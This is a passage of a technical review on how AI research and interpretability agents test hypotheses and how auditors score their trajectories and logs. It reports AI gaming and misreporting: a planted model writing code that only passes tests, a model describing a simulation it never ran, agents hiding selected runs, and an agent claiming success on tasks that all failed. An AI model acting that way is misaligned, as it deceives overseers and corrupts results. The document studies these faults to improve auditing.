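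Evidence from another system could narrow an agent's search. In some runs, the agent could read summaries of conversations between the model and Petri, an automated auditing tool. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from them that other agents almost never considered, such as the idea that the model wanted to preserve itself.

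The summaries did help with some behaviours. Agents found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. The overall success rate fell to 30.9 percent. These agents did test hypotheses, but many of the hypotheses came from others, and testing them left less time to look elsewhere.

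In other runs, the agent had the decisive evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries of one model described its enthusiasm growing as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but agents took it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents asked it general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving it an impossible problem. A record of which tools an agent used would not reveal either mistake.

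Anthropic's remedy for fixation was to run many investigators in parallel and have another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate from 13 to 42 percent. If the runs were independent and the combining agent always recognised a correct finding, n runs would succeed with probability

1 − 0.87ⁿ,

which is 43 percent for four runs and 75 percent for ten. If Anthropic pooled more than about four runs each time, then either the runs tended to make the same mistakes or the combining agent overlooked some correct answers. Both are plausible, since all the investigators shared a design and are likely to have had similar first ideas.

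The improvement also required more computation, so a fairer comparison would give a single investigator the same total computation. Anthropic had used the same hidden-goal model while developing the agents, so both percentages may be higher than they would be on a new model. Pooling helps only to the extent that different investigators fixate on different ideas, because it does not make any one investigator less fixated.

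## Agents that keep rival hypotheses and test between them

Instead of pooling several investigators, developers can build a single agent that keeps several hypotheses at once and looks for experiments on which they disagree. Researchers have built agents like this mostly for guessing games and simulated science, and the agents share a common design:

1. A language model proposes several hypotheses that fit the evidence so far.
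2. The model proposes several candidate experiments.
3. For every pair of hypothesis and experiment, the system predicts the result, either as a definite outcome or as a probability.
4. Software uses these predictions to calculate how well each experiment would separate the hypotheses, usually as its expected information gain.
5. The system runs the experiment with the highest score.
6. The system discards hypotheses that predicted the result badly, or lowers their probabilities, and asks the model for replacements. It then goes back to step 2.

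The language model proposes the tests, but software now chooses which one to run. If the model proposes nine reefs and a blue lake, the software picks the lake, whichever hypothesis the model favours. But if the model proposes only reefs, every candidate scores zero and the calculation can't identify a useful test.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates step 4 with the game of Twenty Questions. The player knows that the mystery person is male and was born in the 20th century, and the candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. Asking whether he was born in Antarctica is useless because the answer is "no" for every candidate. Asking whether he is European has an expected information gain of 0.80 bits, because the candidates split about evenly and the answers are clear.

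Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains only 0.01 bits. The answer is hard to predict, and knowing who he is would barely help. Vague labels make an interpretability agent's tests less informative for the same reason.

### Letting a calculation choose the experiment

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij et al., 2024) tested an early version of this design on a game like Zendo. The player sees one arrangement of coloured blocks that obeys a hidden rule, builds seven more, and learns whether each one obeys it. The player then judges eight test arrangements, half of which obey the rule.

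GPT-4 Turbo proposed the rules, and GPT-3.5 translated each one into a short program, so every rule made a definite prediction about every arrangement. After each experiment, GPT-4 Turbo revised the rules that fitted the results worst and left the best ones alone. The score is the total probability the system gave to the right answers, so giving every answer a 50% chance would score 4 out of 8.

| How the system chose each experiment | Score out of 8 |
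|---|---|
| It asked the language model for a good experiment | 4.72 |
| It built a random arrangement | 5.84 |
| It took the highest information gain among ten candidates | 6.55 |

The language model's own choices were worse than random ones, and with them the system did only slightly better than guessing. Human players averaged 5.26.

The improvement came from the calculation, not from better candidates, since software that picked from ten random arrangements also scored 6.55. The prompt may matter too. When the researchers asked the model for experiments that would support or falsify each hypothesis, the system scored 5.73 even when it generated only one candidate and had nothing to choose from. This was a full point higher than when they simply asked the model for a good experiment.

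Random candidates would probably do much worse on sparse features, which random sentences rarely activate. The advantage of choosing by information gain may be smaller for real units, which follow their labels only loosely. When the system assumed that rules could sometimes fail, its lead over random experiments fell from 0.71 points to 0.32. But the hidden rules in this game never failed, so the assumption was wrong here, and the smaller lead is only weak evidence about noisy units.

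### How far models fall short of the best experiment

Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, measured the quality of models' choices directly. Their benchmark has ten simulated problems, such as locating hidden sources of a signal or predicting how an infection spreads. The researchers know the equations behind each problem, so they can estimate the expected information gain of any experiment. An agent's regret is

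regret = (highest expected gain among 100 random experiments) − (expected gain of the agent's experiment).

An agent with zero regret may still have missed a better experiment outside the 100 sampled at random. The calculation also uses the correct equations and treats only their parameters as unknown, so an agent that misunderstands the problem can choose sensibly given its beliefs and still have high regret. Agents therefore can't lower their regret by being overconfident, but high regret may reflect poor hypotheses as well as poor choice of experiments.

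GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models tested. Qwen-32B had higher regret but still predicted well on some problems, so good predictions don't always come with low regret.

More experiments did not always help GPT-4o either. Gandhi and colleagues report errors on a scale where 0 is the error from always predicting the average. Over ten experiments, GPT-4o's error in predicting the size of a falcon population fell from 1.95 to −0.57, but its error in predicting whether someone would take a small reward now or a larger one later rose from 0.32 to 0.87. The researchers think the model read too much into a few observations. On other problems, models kept a strong early assumption, for example that a signal was symmetrical around the centre of the map. Models often did better on these problems when the researchers hid what the problem was about.

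Giving GPT-4o software for building statistical models did not reliably help, because it often fitted straight lines to curved relationships. An information gain calculated from a straight-line model would have pointed it towards the wrong experiments. (*BoxingGym* also includes two problems in which a language model plays the human participants. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) leaves these out of its own tests because they reveal the preferences of that language model instead of a mechanism.)

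Choudhury and colleagues measured success at Twenty Questions instead of regret. Their system won 37.4 percentage points more often, on average, than the same language models did when they asked their own questions, and it did no worse in any set-up. GPT-4o often proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers, so the system also checks each candidate against all of those answers and drops any that don't fit. Some of the gain may come from these checks rather than from better questions.

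### An interpretability agent with competing labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando apply part of this design to the features of Gemma-2 language models. Their agent keeps several competing labels for a feature. To test each label, it writes a set of prompts, half of which should activate the feature.

The agent then scores each label on seven metrics. Two measure how far the activations on the activating prompts exceed those on the controls. Four use a language model to judge how well the label fits the texts or words that activated the feature, and the seventh compares the label with the texts numerically. The agent ranks the labels on each metric and averages each label's ranks.

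The agent uses poor scores to decide how to revise a label. If a language model can't use the label to tell activating texts from controls, for example, the agent treats the label as too broad. Its instructions require new labels to differ from earlier ones in both meaning and structure.

If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports both, as it did for a feature whose two best labels were "Coding snippets and equations" and "Terms related to medical research and methodologies". This is an advantage over systems that assume exactly one hypothesis is right, because a feature may respond to both kinds of input.

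However, the agent writes its prompts for one label at a time. The procedure has no step for finding a prompt on which two labels predict different results, so two rival labels can each pass their own tests without the agent running a test that distinguishes them.

The detailed results also weaken the case that revision improved the labels. If all five labels were equally good, one of the four revisions would come first for 80 percent of features by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results for 200 features in one layer were close to this, with the original first for 20.5 percent and each revision first for between 17.5 and 24.5 percent. With GPT-4o mini, on 1,500 features in another layer, the original came first for 39.1 percent and no single revision for more than 18.1 percent, so a typical revision was probably worse than the label it replaced. Claude 4 Sonnet's original labels came first for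 10 of 60 features, compared with the 12 expected by chance.

The agent may still be useful, since it can keep the best of its five labels. A fair test would compare that label with the best of five one-shot labels, chosen by the same metrics.

### When the rivals are paraphrases

One of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's case studies shows that revision can fix some problems with a label but miss others. The one-shot label for a feature described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the feature's strongest examples were in informal French. All four revisions mentioned French, a clear improvement.

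But all four revisions also described informal French in discussions of technology, in slightly different words. Two that were almost identical scored 2.24 and −0.72 on one metric, the gap between the average activations on the two sets of prompts divided by the spread of those activations. The metric depends only on the activations, so the difference came from the prompts the agent happened to write, and ranking labels this similar mostly means ranking their prompts.

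Paraphrases also distort the calculation of information gain. An agent that gave the five labels equal probabilities would appear to have 2.32 bits of uncertainty. But if the four revisions are one hypothesis, there are only two hypotheses, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and at most 0.72 bits to gain. The agent would also have raised the probability of its favoured hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8 just by rewording it.

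Comparing the labels' predictions is a better check than comparing their wording. If two labels predict the same result for every candidate prompt, the agent should count them as one hypothesis until it finds a prompt for which their predictions differ. For the French feature, it could have considered four simple rivals: informal French, French about technology, informal writing about technology in any language, and informal French about technology. The table assumes the four are equally likely and that the feature responds without noise.

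| Prompt | Hypotheses that predict a response | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Casual French post about a broken laptop | all four | 0.00 |
| Casual French recipe | informal French | 0.81 |
| Formal French computer manual | French about technology | 0.81 |
| Casual English post about a broken laptop | informal writing about technology | 0.81 |

The last three prompts together identify the right hypothesis, if it is on the list. If none of them activates the feature, the feature responds only to text with all three properties, as described in the revised labels. If the recipe and the manual both activate it, all four hypotheses are wrong, and the feature may respond to any French text.

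### Counting false positives across many tests

An agent that runs many tests can also be misled by chance, especially if it keeps testing until something passes. If a useless label has a 5 percent chance of passing any one test, it has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests, and that chance rises with each further test.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present POPPER in *Automated hypothesis validation with agentic sequential falsifications*. POPPER plans attempts to refute a hypothesis and controls the false-positive rate across the whole sequence of tests.

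E-values can limit how often an agent accepts false claims. An e-value is a score for one test that averages at most 1 if the claim is false. The agent multiplies the scores from successive tests and accepts the claim if the product reaches 20. If the claim is false, the chance of the product ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the agent stops testing. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars.

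Suppose an agent claims that a feature responds more strongly to French than to English. It writes a French sentence, translates it into English, and compares the two activations. If the language makes no difference, the two versions are equally likely to score higher. The agent could multiply its total by 1.6 when the French version scores higher and by 0.4 when the English one does, since the two multipliers average 1. Seven French wins in a row would bring the total to about 27, which is enough to accept the claim. With one English win among the tests, the agent would need nine French wins.

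The agent can choose each new test based on earlier results, but the guarantee holds only if it counts every test it runs, including the failures.

The guarantee also covers only the claim as the agent has framed it. If the French sentences were all casual posts about laptops, the agent would correctly conclude that the feature activates more strongly on them than on their English translations, but it would not know whether the feature also depends on the casual style or the topic. Controlling false positives limits how often an agent mistakes chance for a pattern, but the agent still needs rival hypotheses to find out which properties of the text activate the feature.

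### Do reasoning models still need the software?

Systems like *BED-LLM* leave most of the probability calculations to software because earlier language models did them badly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether newer models still need this help. In one task, models had to update the probabilities of a set of invented proteins, given each protein's starting probability, the exact distributions of the proteins' properties, and some experimental results.

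The models did this poorly without reasoning, but were almost exactly right with it. In one example, the correct probabilities for the two remaining candidate proteins were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning and the correct values with it.

A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but in an example where it could not run code, it described a simulation it had not run and gave one protein a probability of 0.847, when the correct value was 0.261. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and got 0.266.

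Filbry and colleagues also compared *BED-LLM* with a single prompt on Twenty Questions. The prompt worked about as well with three recent reasoning models, and the researchers conclude that the outer software may no longer be necessary. But the prompt told the model to list up to ten possible animals, propose up to ten questions, calculate the expected information gain of each and ask the best one. The experiment therefore shows that a reasoning model can follow this procedure by itself, but not that it would choose good questions without being told how.

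Updating probabilities is also only part of an interpretability agent's job. In the protein task, the right answer was always on the list, and the researchers supplied the exact chance of each result. Nobody can give an agent a complete list of what a feature might respond to, or the exact chance that an "informal French" feature will fire on a recipe. MAIA chose its underwater label without testing a more general rival, and updating probabilities perfectly would not have supplied one.

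Keeping the probabilities in one place still seems wise. When Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026, it gave a 35 percent chance that one would happen and, in a separate conversation, an 88 percent chance that none would. Contradictions like this were common across conversations but much rarer within one. An agent that asks about each hypothesis in a separate call could therefore get inconsistent probabilities, unless software corrects them.

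There is also evidence that added structure still helps strong models. The agent in *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a set of rival causal models and looks for the experiment on which their predictions differ most. It records the predictions before running the experiment. When a prediction fails, the agent revises the causal models and rejects any revision that contradicts earlier results.

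*EvoSCM* tested this on simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. With GPT-5.4, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 1.9 percent for an ordinary agent to 38.1 percent, and with GPT-5.5 it rose from 7.3 to 56.4 percent. With both models, the agent also used fewer rounds of experiments. But *EvoSCM* changes how the agent revises its hypotheses as well as how it chooses experiments, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed.

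The form of the hypotheses may also matter. PiEvo, which revises principles written in ordinary language, succeeded in 1.8 percent of first attempts with GPT-5.4 and 9.1 percent with GPT-5.5, about the same as the ordinary agent. A principle in words may be more open to interpretation than a causal model, which can predict a number. Labels for neurons and features are also written in words, so the large gains from *EvoSCM* may not carry over to them.

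Zhao and colleagues describe a similar system, LLM-AutoSciLab, which Kabra and colleagues introduced in 2026. It also develops competing hypotheses and selects experiments that distinguish between them. *EvoSCM* also outperformed ordinary agents on the Kabra group's benchmark for working out gene networks.

### What it costs

Revising and testing labels takes many more calls to a language model than writing them in one shot. For each feature, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent made 13 calls to GPT-4o mini instead of one, took about three minutes instead of seven seconds, and cost 0.6 cents instead of 0.02 cents. At that price, labelling all 131,072 features in the layer that SAEScientist-Bench used would cost about $800. It would cost about $16,000 at the 12 cents per feature that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate for GPT-5.4.

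Comparing every label with every candidate experiment would add to this. Five labels and ten prompts require 50 predictions in each round, and reasoning models can write more than necessary for each one. Filbry and colleagues found that the models kept checking correct answers for thousands of words.

Running only the best experiment makes sense when experiments use a scarce resource, such as an astronomer's telescope time. For a text feature, running a prompt through the target model usually takes much less compute than having a language model predict the result under each label. An agent that has already made all 50 predictions should therefore run all ten prompts. It still needs to write prompts for which the labels imply different results. Choosing the best experiment matters more when each one is slow, as image generation can be.

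## How to score an agent's trajectory step by step

An auditor can grade an agent's experiments with the same calculation that helps the agent choose them. If the auditor knows which hypotheses were being considered, what each one predicted and what else the agent could have tried, they can work out how useful each test was. Judging only the final explanation is harder because, as Haklay and colleagues point out, agents' explanations are open-ended, vary between runs and often have no known correct answer to compare them with.

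### What the log must contain

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah used a language model to look for methodological flaws in papers written by AI research systems. Its accuracy was 51 percent when given only the paper and 74 percent when also given the logs and code. In one run, a system reported 71 percent accuracy on data whose noisy labels should have capped accuracy at 70 percent. The system had used only part of the data, which was clear from the code but not stated in its paper.

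To audit an interpretability agent's choice of experiments, the log needs:

1. the current hypothesis and any rivals before each experiment, with the result each one predicts and the activation that will count as a response
2. the exact input or intervention, and the raw result
3. every run, including those that crashed and those the agent discarded
4. the revision the agent made after each result, if any
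5. the reason for stopping, and the final report with its earlier drafts.

The software that runs the agent should write this log, because an agent that keeps its own can leave things out, as MAIA can. The order of entries also matters. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) scores research agents from their logs and requires an exact quotation from the step where a claim first appeared, so an agent can't pretend afterwards that it foresaw a result.

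Existing formats are often incomplete. The template in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) has seven fields for each hypothesis and keeps discarded hypotheses, but it has no field for the predicted result. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system logs every prompt and sorts them in advance into predicted positives and controls, which gives an auditor a good start.

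Earlier drafts are useful because reports change. In a *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) experiment, three automated auditors all missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose and evaluate a model.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a log that meets many of these requirements. Under its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, an agent runs experiments as usual but manages its hypotheses through a registry. Each hypothesis has an identifier, a statement, a predicted observable result, a probability and links to any hypotheses it came from. Every change adds an entry, and nobody can overwrite earlier ones.

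The agent can change a hypothesis's probability only by attaching evidence. If the evidence is a computation or analysis, the agent must also certify that the result is trustworthy. It can mark a hypothesis "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. In one case, the agent proposed a hypothesis at 0.35, lowered the probability to 0.16 after attaching evidence, and marked the hypothesis refuted. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it shelves the hypothesis and gives a reason.

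Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours, and why. On one question, they compared it with an ordinary planning agent, running each three times with the same language model, GPT-5.5, and the same computational tools. The planning agent never explicitly updated a belief, and tests made up 83 percent of its classified steps. With the protocol, a belief update came directly after evidence 78 percent of the time.

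Part of this difference comes from how Takahara and Mizoguchi counted steps. When an agent using the protocol attached evidence and changed a probability, they counted that single action as both evidence and a belief update. The planning agent had no such tool, so a language model had to find any updates in its prose. The experiment shows that the protocol produces a much clearer record, but it doesn't show that the protocol produces better science, because they did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' answers.

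Every hypothesis to which the agent initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely.

The protocol would not prevent the mistake in the reef example. The agent states its own probabilities, certifies its own evidence and attaches each result to one hypothesis at a time. It could attach ten reef results to "underwater scenes", raise the probability to 0.8 and mark the label supported, even though the hypothesis "any water" also predicted all ten. An auditor could find this mistake in the log, but only by comparing the hypotheses' predictions.

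An auditor also needs the software's own list of runs, because agents don't always use the registry. In one run with an older model, GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

### Six scores

Even a complete log records only what an agent tried, as *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) points out, and doesn't directly specify which conclusions the results support. The auditor first has to decide which entries are tests. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) offers workable definitions. A hypothesis is a revisable claim, a test is any action that seeks information to evaluate one, and apart from the task description, only what the tools return counts as evidence. The auditor can then calculate six scores:

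- **Positive share:** positive tests divided by all tests.
- **Discriminating share:** tests on which at least two remaining hypotheses predicted different results, divided by all tests.
- **Information ratio:** the total expected information gain of the chosen tests, divided by the total for the best test available at each step.
- **Revision rate:** results that contradicted the hypothesis and led to a revision, divided by all results that contradicted it.
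- **Remaining uncertainty:** the entropy of the hypotheses when the agent stopped, in bits.
- **Unreported share:** runs missing from the final report, divided by all runs.

The positive share carries the same information as Jhaveri and colleagues' ratio of incompatible to compatible tests. A high positive share is not necessarily a fault, although Bertolazzi and colleagues call the measure "confirmation bias".

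To compute the information ratio, the auditor needs a pool of experiments that the agent could have run with similar resources. Gandhi and colleagues used 100 random experiments. A random pool would be too lenient for a sparse feature, because random sentences would rarely activate it under any hypothesis, so even a poor test would score well by comparison. A better pool would include exemplars with one property changed.

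Noise reduces the information expected from both the chosen test and the best test, so the ratio between them changes little. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) assumed that one answer in ten was wrong in a version of the game Battleship. At that error rate, the murky green water test would give 0.46 bits instead of 0.88, but its ratio to the best test would fall only from 0.88 to 0.86.

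*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) scores questions by the information they actually yielded. This works when averaged over many games, but it would reward luck in a single trajectory.

Shi and colleagues' rules are a good model for scoring the revision rate. They give an agent credit for a contradicted idea if it repaired the idea and a later run supported the change, or if it stated why the idea failed. They exclude contradictions that the agent traced to a broken run. If an agent had fewer than five opportunities, they report the counts but no score, so an agent that addressed all three of its contradicted ideas received no score. An auditor of labels should also give no credit for rewording, such as changing "dogs" to "canine animals".

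### Auditing the reef agent

Suppose an agent is studying the reef unit. It tests pictures of a reef, a second reef and then murky green water without fish. The unit fires each time, and the agent reports "underwater scenes". The auditor uses the four hypotheses with their starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, takes the seven pictures from the earlier table as the pool, and assumes no noise.

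| Picture | Type of test | Expected gain (bits) | Best available (bits) | Probability of "underwater scenes" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reef | positive | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Second reef | positive | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Murky green water, no fish | positive | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The remaining probability of 0.43 is on "any water", so the agent stopped with 0.99 bits of uncertainty. Testing a picture of a blue lake seen from the shore would have shown which hypothesis was right, because "any water" predicts a response and "underwater scenes" does not.

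| Score | Result | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share | 3 of 3 | The agent tried nothing outside its label | The murky water could have refuted the label |
| Discriminating share | 1 of 3 | Neither reef could separate any rivals | How well the murky water separated them |
| Information ratio | 0.29 | The agent passed up most of the available information | Whether the agent understood the results |
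| Revision rate | no score | Nothing, because no result contradicted the label | The reefs could not have contradicted it |
| Remaining uncertainty | 0.99 bits | The label was only slightly more likely than its main rival | Whether poor choices or bad luck left the uncertainty |
| Unreported share | 0 of 3, if the report lists every test | The agent hid no runs | The report doesn't mention "any water" |

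How harshly to judge the result partly depends on why the agent stopped. If it ran out of budget, it can be excused for stopping with two hypotheses left, but it should have reported both. If it stopped because it was confident, it also misjudged its evidence.

The positive share is a poor guide by itself. Suppose a second agent tests a red car twice and then a brown river. All its tests are negative, so its positive share is zero, but its discriminating share and information ratio are the same as the first agent's. The river test leaves no uncertainty if the unit responds to any water, but 1.38 bits if it responds to underwater scenes. Because the remaining uncertainty depends on luck as well as the agent's choice of tests, the auditor should read it alongside the information ratio.

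Scoring tests without considering rival hypotheses can reverse their ranking. One of Shi and colleagues' measures credits a test if it is the first to support or contradict something the agent has stated, or if it reverses an earlier result. If the reef agent had stated only "underwater scenes", the first reef test would earn credit but the murky water test would not.

An auditor that works during the run can also improve the run. The live auditor in *MatHarness* (2026) checks, among other things, whether an agent has ignored contradictory observations or silently dropped tasks. A similar auditor could have suggested the lake as a test before the reef agent stopped, but the trajectory would no longer show how well the agent chooses tests unaided.

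### Misread results and missing runs

An agent can choose informative tests and still use the results badly. In Grand and colleagues' game, software that picked the most informative of several questions helped two weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, ask better questions but hardly improved their aim. The six scores also don't detect an agent that reads unclear results in its own favour, unless the auditor applies the response threshold the agent set beforehand.

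If the log includes probabilities, the auditor can calculate a further score. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the fact that a rational reasoner shouldn't be able to predict which way its own belief will move. They fit a straight line through many updates,

change in belief = a + M × starting belief,

and take M as the score. If beliefs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, then M is 0.5, because the agent became surer of whatever it already leaned towards. He and colleagues found positive scores across many models and tasks, and higher scores went with less accurate forecasts.

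A positive score doesn't prove bias, because an agent that starts out too cautious will also tend to move further in the direction it already leaned. The score also doesn't measure how well the agent chooses its tests. An agent that tested only reefs and correctly left "underwater scenes" at 0.4 would add nothing to M, even though it had learned nothing.

The unreported share matters because some agents do select what they report. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection, if at all. By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that a review of two agents' calls and code found no hidden experiments, and that the agents had dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results. An auditor should count unreported contradictions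 separately, since omitting one test in which a horse activated a "dog" unit is worse than omitting ten crashed runs.

Some selection leaves no missing runs, because an agent may choose its analysis after seeing which one looks best. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, detect this by resetting an agent and replaying it on parts of its data. They calculate

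λ = (how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable) / (how often it chooses that analysis overall).

By Bayes' rule, the auditor should multiply the reported p-value by λ. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect. In one application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, so λ was 2.42. This raises a p-value of 0.03 to 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05.

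This correction assumes a fixed dataset, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent that generates its own inputs. But an auditor could rerun an interpretability agent with a different sample of exemplars and see whether it reaches the same label.

### Building a list of rivals

An auditor who has to supply the rival hypotheses should use only the evidence the agent had before its first test, and should finish the list before reading what the agent did next.

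The exemplars may suggest several hypotheses. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) crops the images that most activate a neuron to remove irrelevant background, groups similar crops and writes a hypothesis for each group. This could separate fish from water in the reef pictures, but not "blue images" from "underwater scenes" if every crop of water was blue.

A language model can suggest more rival hypotheses. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) uses a small model to generate many hypotheses and a larger one to condense them into a main hypothesis and alternatives. An auditor who copies this should use a different model from the one that drove the agent, since the agent's model may miss the same rivals again. The auditor can also vary the agent's label by writing a broader hypothesis, a narrower one and one that only partly overlaps with it. For "underwater scenes", these could be "any water", "coral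 reefs" and "blue images".

The auditor should then remove hypotheses that contradict the exemplars and merge any that make the same prediction for every picture in the pool. The probabilities are harder to justify because, as *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) notes, the true information gain depends on an unknown distribution, which a model's own samples only approximate. Equal probabilities are a sensible default, since how often a model suggests a hypothesis mostly reflects how easily the model produces it rather than how likely it is to be true.

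The choice of list can change the verdict. The next table shows the reef audit repeated with four lists. The last list also includes the possibility that the unit was responding to an oddity in the original exemplar, such as a watermark, and gives it a probability of 0.1.

| Auditor's list | Gain from the three tests (bits) | Information ratio | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 0, 0, 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
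| Same four, equally likely | 0, 0, 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Original without "any water" | 0, 0, 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Original plus an oddity in the exemplar | 0.47, 0, 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

If the list of hypotheses leaves out "any water", the agent appears to have stopped at exactly the right moment. Its first reef test was a reasonable check if the list includes the watermark. The second reef test gives no information under any of the lists, so criticizing the agent for running it is much safer than relying on the exact value of the information ratio.

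An auditor can also make any agent look careless by adding far-fetched rival hypotheses, such as "underwater scenes except those photographed on Tuesdays", because each one that survives the tests adds to the remaining uncertainty. Only rivals about as obvious as "any water" should count against the agent. When it is unclear whether a rival is obvious enough, two auditors can write their lists independently and report the scores from both lists.

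## What audits of trajectories have found and what they can miss

Calculating expected information gain requires writing a list of rival hypotheses for every trajectory, which takes time. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues audited trajectories without such lists. A language model labelled and linked the steps of each trajectory, and software then searched for gaps, such as a hypothesis that no test addressed.

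### Ignored results and untested claims

The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mostly required following a procedure, such as simulating molecules. Others required testing hypotheses, such as identifying unknown metal ions in a solution or working out a hidden network of resistors. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. All three models are more than a year old and much weaker than newer ones, such as the Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 models in the SAEScientist-Bench results.

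Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a sample of these runs as, for example, a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence or judgment, and quoted the words that supported the label. In a second pass, it linked hypotheses to the tests that addressed them and results to the judgments they informed. If the reef agent had written "this unit may respond to any water" and never tested the idea, that hypothesis would have had no link to a test and would have counted as an untested claim.

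The table shows the percentage of trajectories that contained each pattern.

| Pattern | Overall | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored a result | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Left a claim untested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Never updated a belief | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Ran several tests that converged on one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |
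| Committed to an answer on one-sided evidence | – | 6 | 13 | 9 |

(The text of the paper's appendix gives different figures for individual models, including a revision rate of only 4 percent for Claude. The figures here are the ones consistent with the overall rates.)

The fault in the last row is the closest to confirmation bias and is one of the rarer ones. But the labels don't include what the agent expected each test to show, so the audit can't measure how many tests were positive.

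In one run, Claude was identifying a molecule from its spectra. Its candidate, an isopropyl ester, should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. Claude wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but submitted it anyway because simulations "can have errors". Under Gershman's argument, an investigator may blame the equipment, but Claude gave only a general reason for doubting this simulation.

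The 68 percent figure for ignored results probably makes the agents look worse than they were. A trajectory is included if the agent left even one result unused, and every tool output counts as evidence, even a list of files. If an agent overlooked one result in twenty at random, 64 percent of runs with twenty results would contain at least one overlooked result. This may be why Claude, which performed best and tended to call the most tools, also had the highest rate. Never updating a belief isn't always a fault either, since the agent's first hypothesis may have been right.

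### How far the labels agree with people

Three experts checked the labels and links on 25 trajectories. They agreed with the language model 95.7 percent of the time and with each other 92.6 percent of the time. But Cohen's kappa for their agreement with each other was only 0.067, which is barely better than chance.

Kappa is so low because the experts accepted nearly every label, so any two would have agreed about 92 percent of the time by chance. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that adjusts for this imbalance, which gives 0.853. But when one expert rejected a label, the others seldom rejected the same one, so the check provides little evidence that people can agree on which labels are wrong.

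A bigger problem is that the experts appear to have judged only the labels and links the model made. The model had instructions to leave out uncertain links, and a missing link makes a result look ignored or a claim look untested. High agreement on the existing links doesn't measure how many are missing.

### Whether the scaffold matters

A scaffold is the software that formats a model's prompts, runs its tools and returns the results. Ríos-García and colleagues estimated that differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5 percent. They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the faults they found.

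However, the researchers compared only two simple scaffolds. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, and in the other it made tool calls in a fixed format. Neither required the agent to keep rival hypotheses, predict results or check its conclusion before finishing. The small percentage shows only that these two designs had similar effects. The researchers also labelled trajectories from only the first scaffold, so the rates in the table don't show whether the faults persist when the scaffold changes.

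Designs that do require such steps have helped. HyVE's validation stage improved its accuracy with some underlying models, and *EvoSCM* succeeded far more often than an ordinary agent using the same model. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce published social science results, and GPT-5.4 did better with one scaffold, OpenCode, than with two others. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Once software enforced the checks, the agent's claims matched the verified results, though this doesn't necessarily mean it got better at the tasks.

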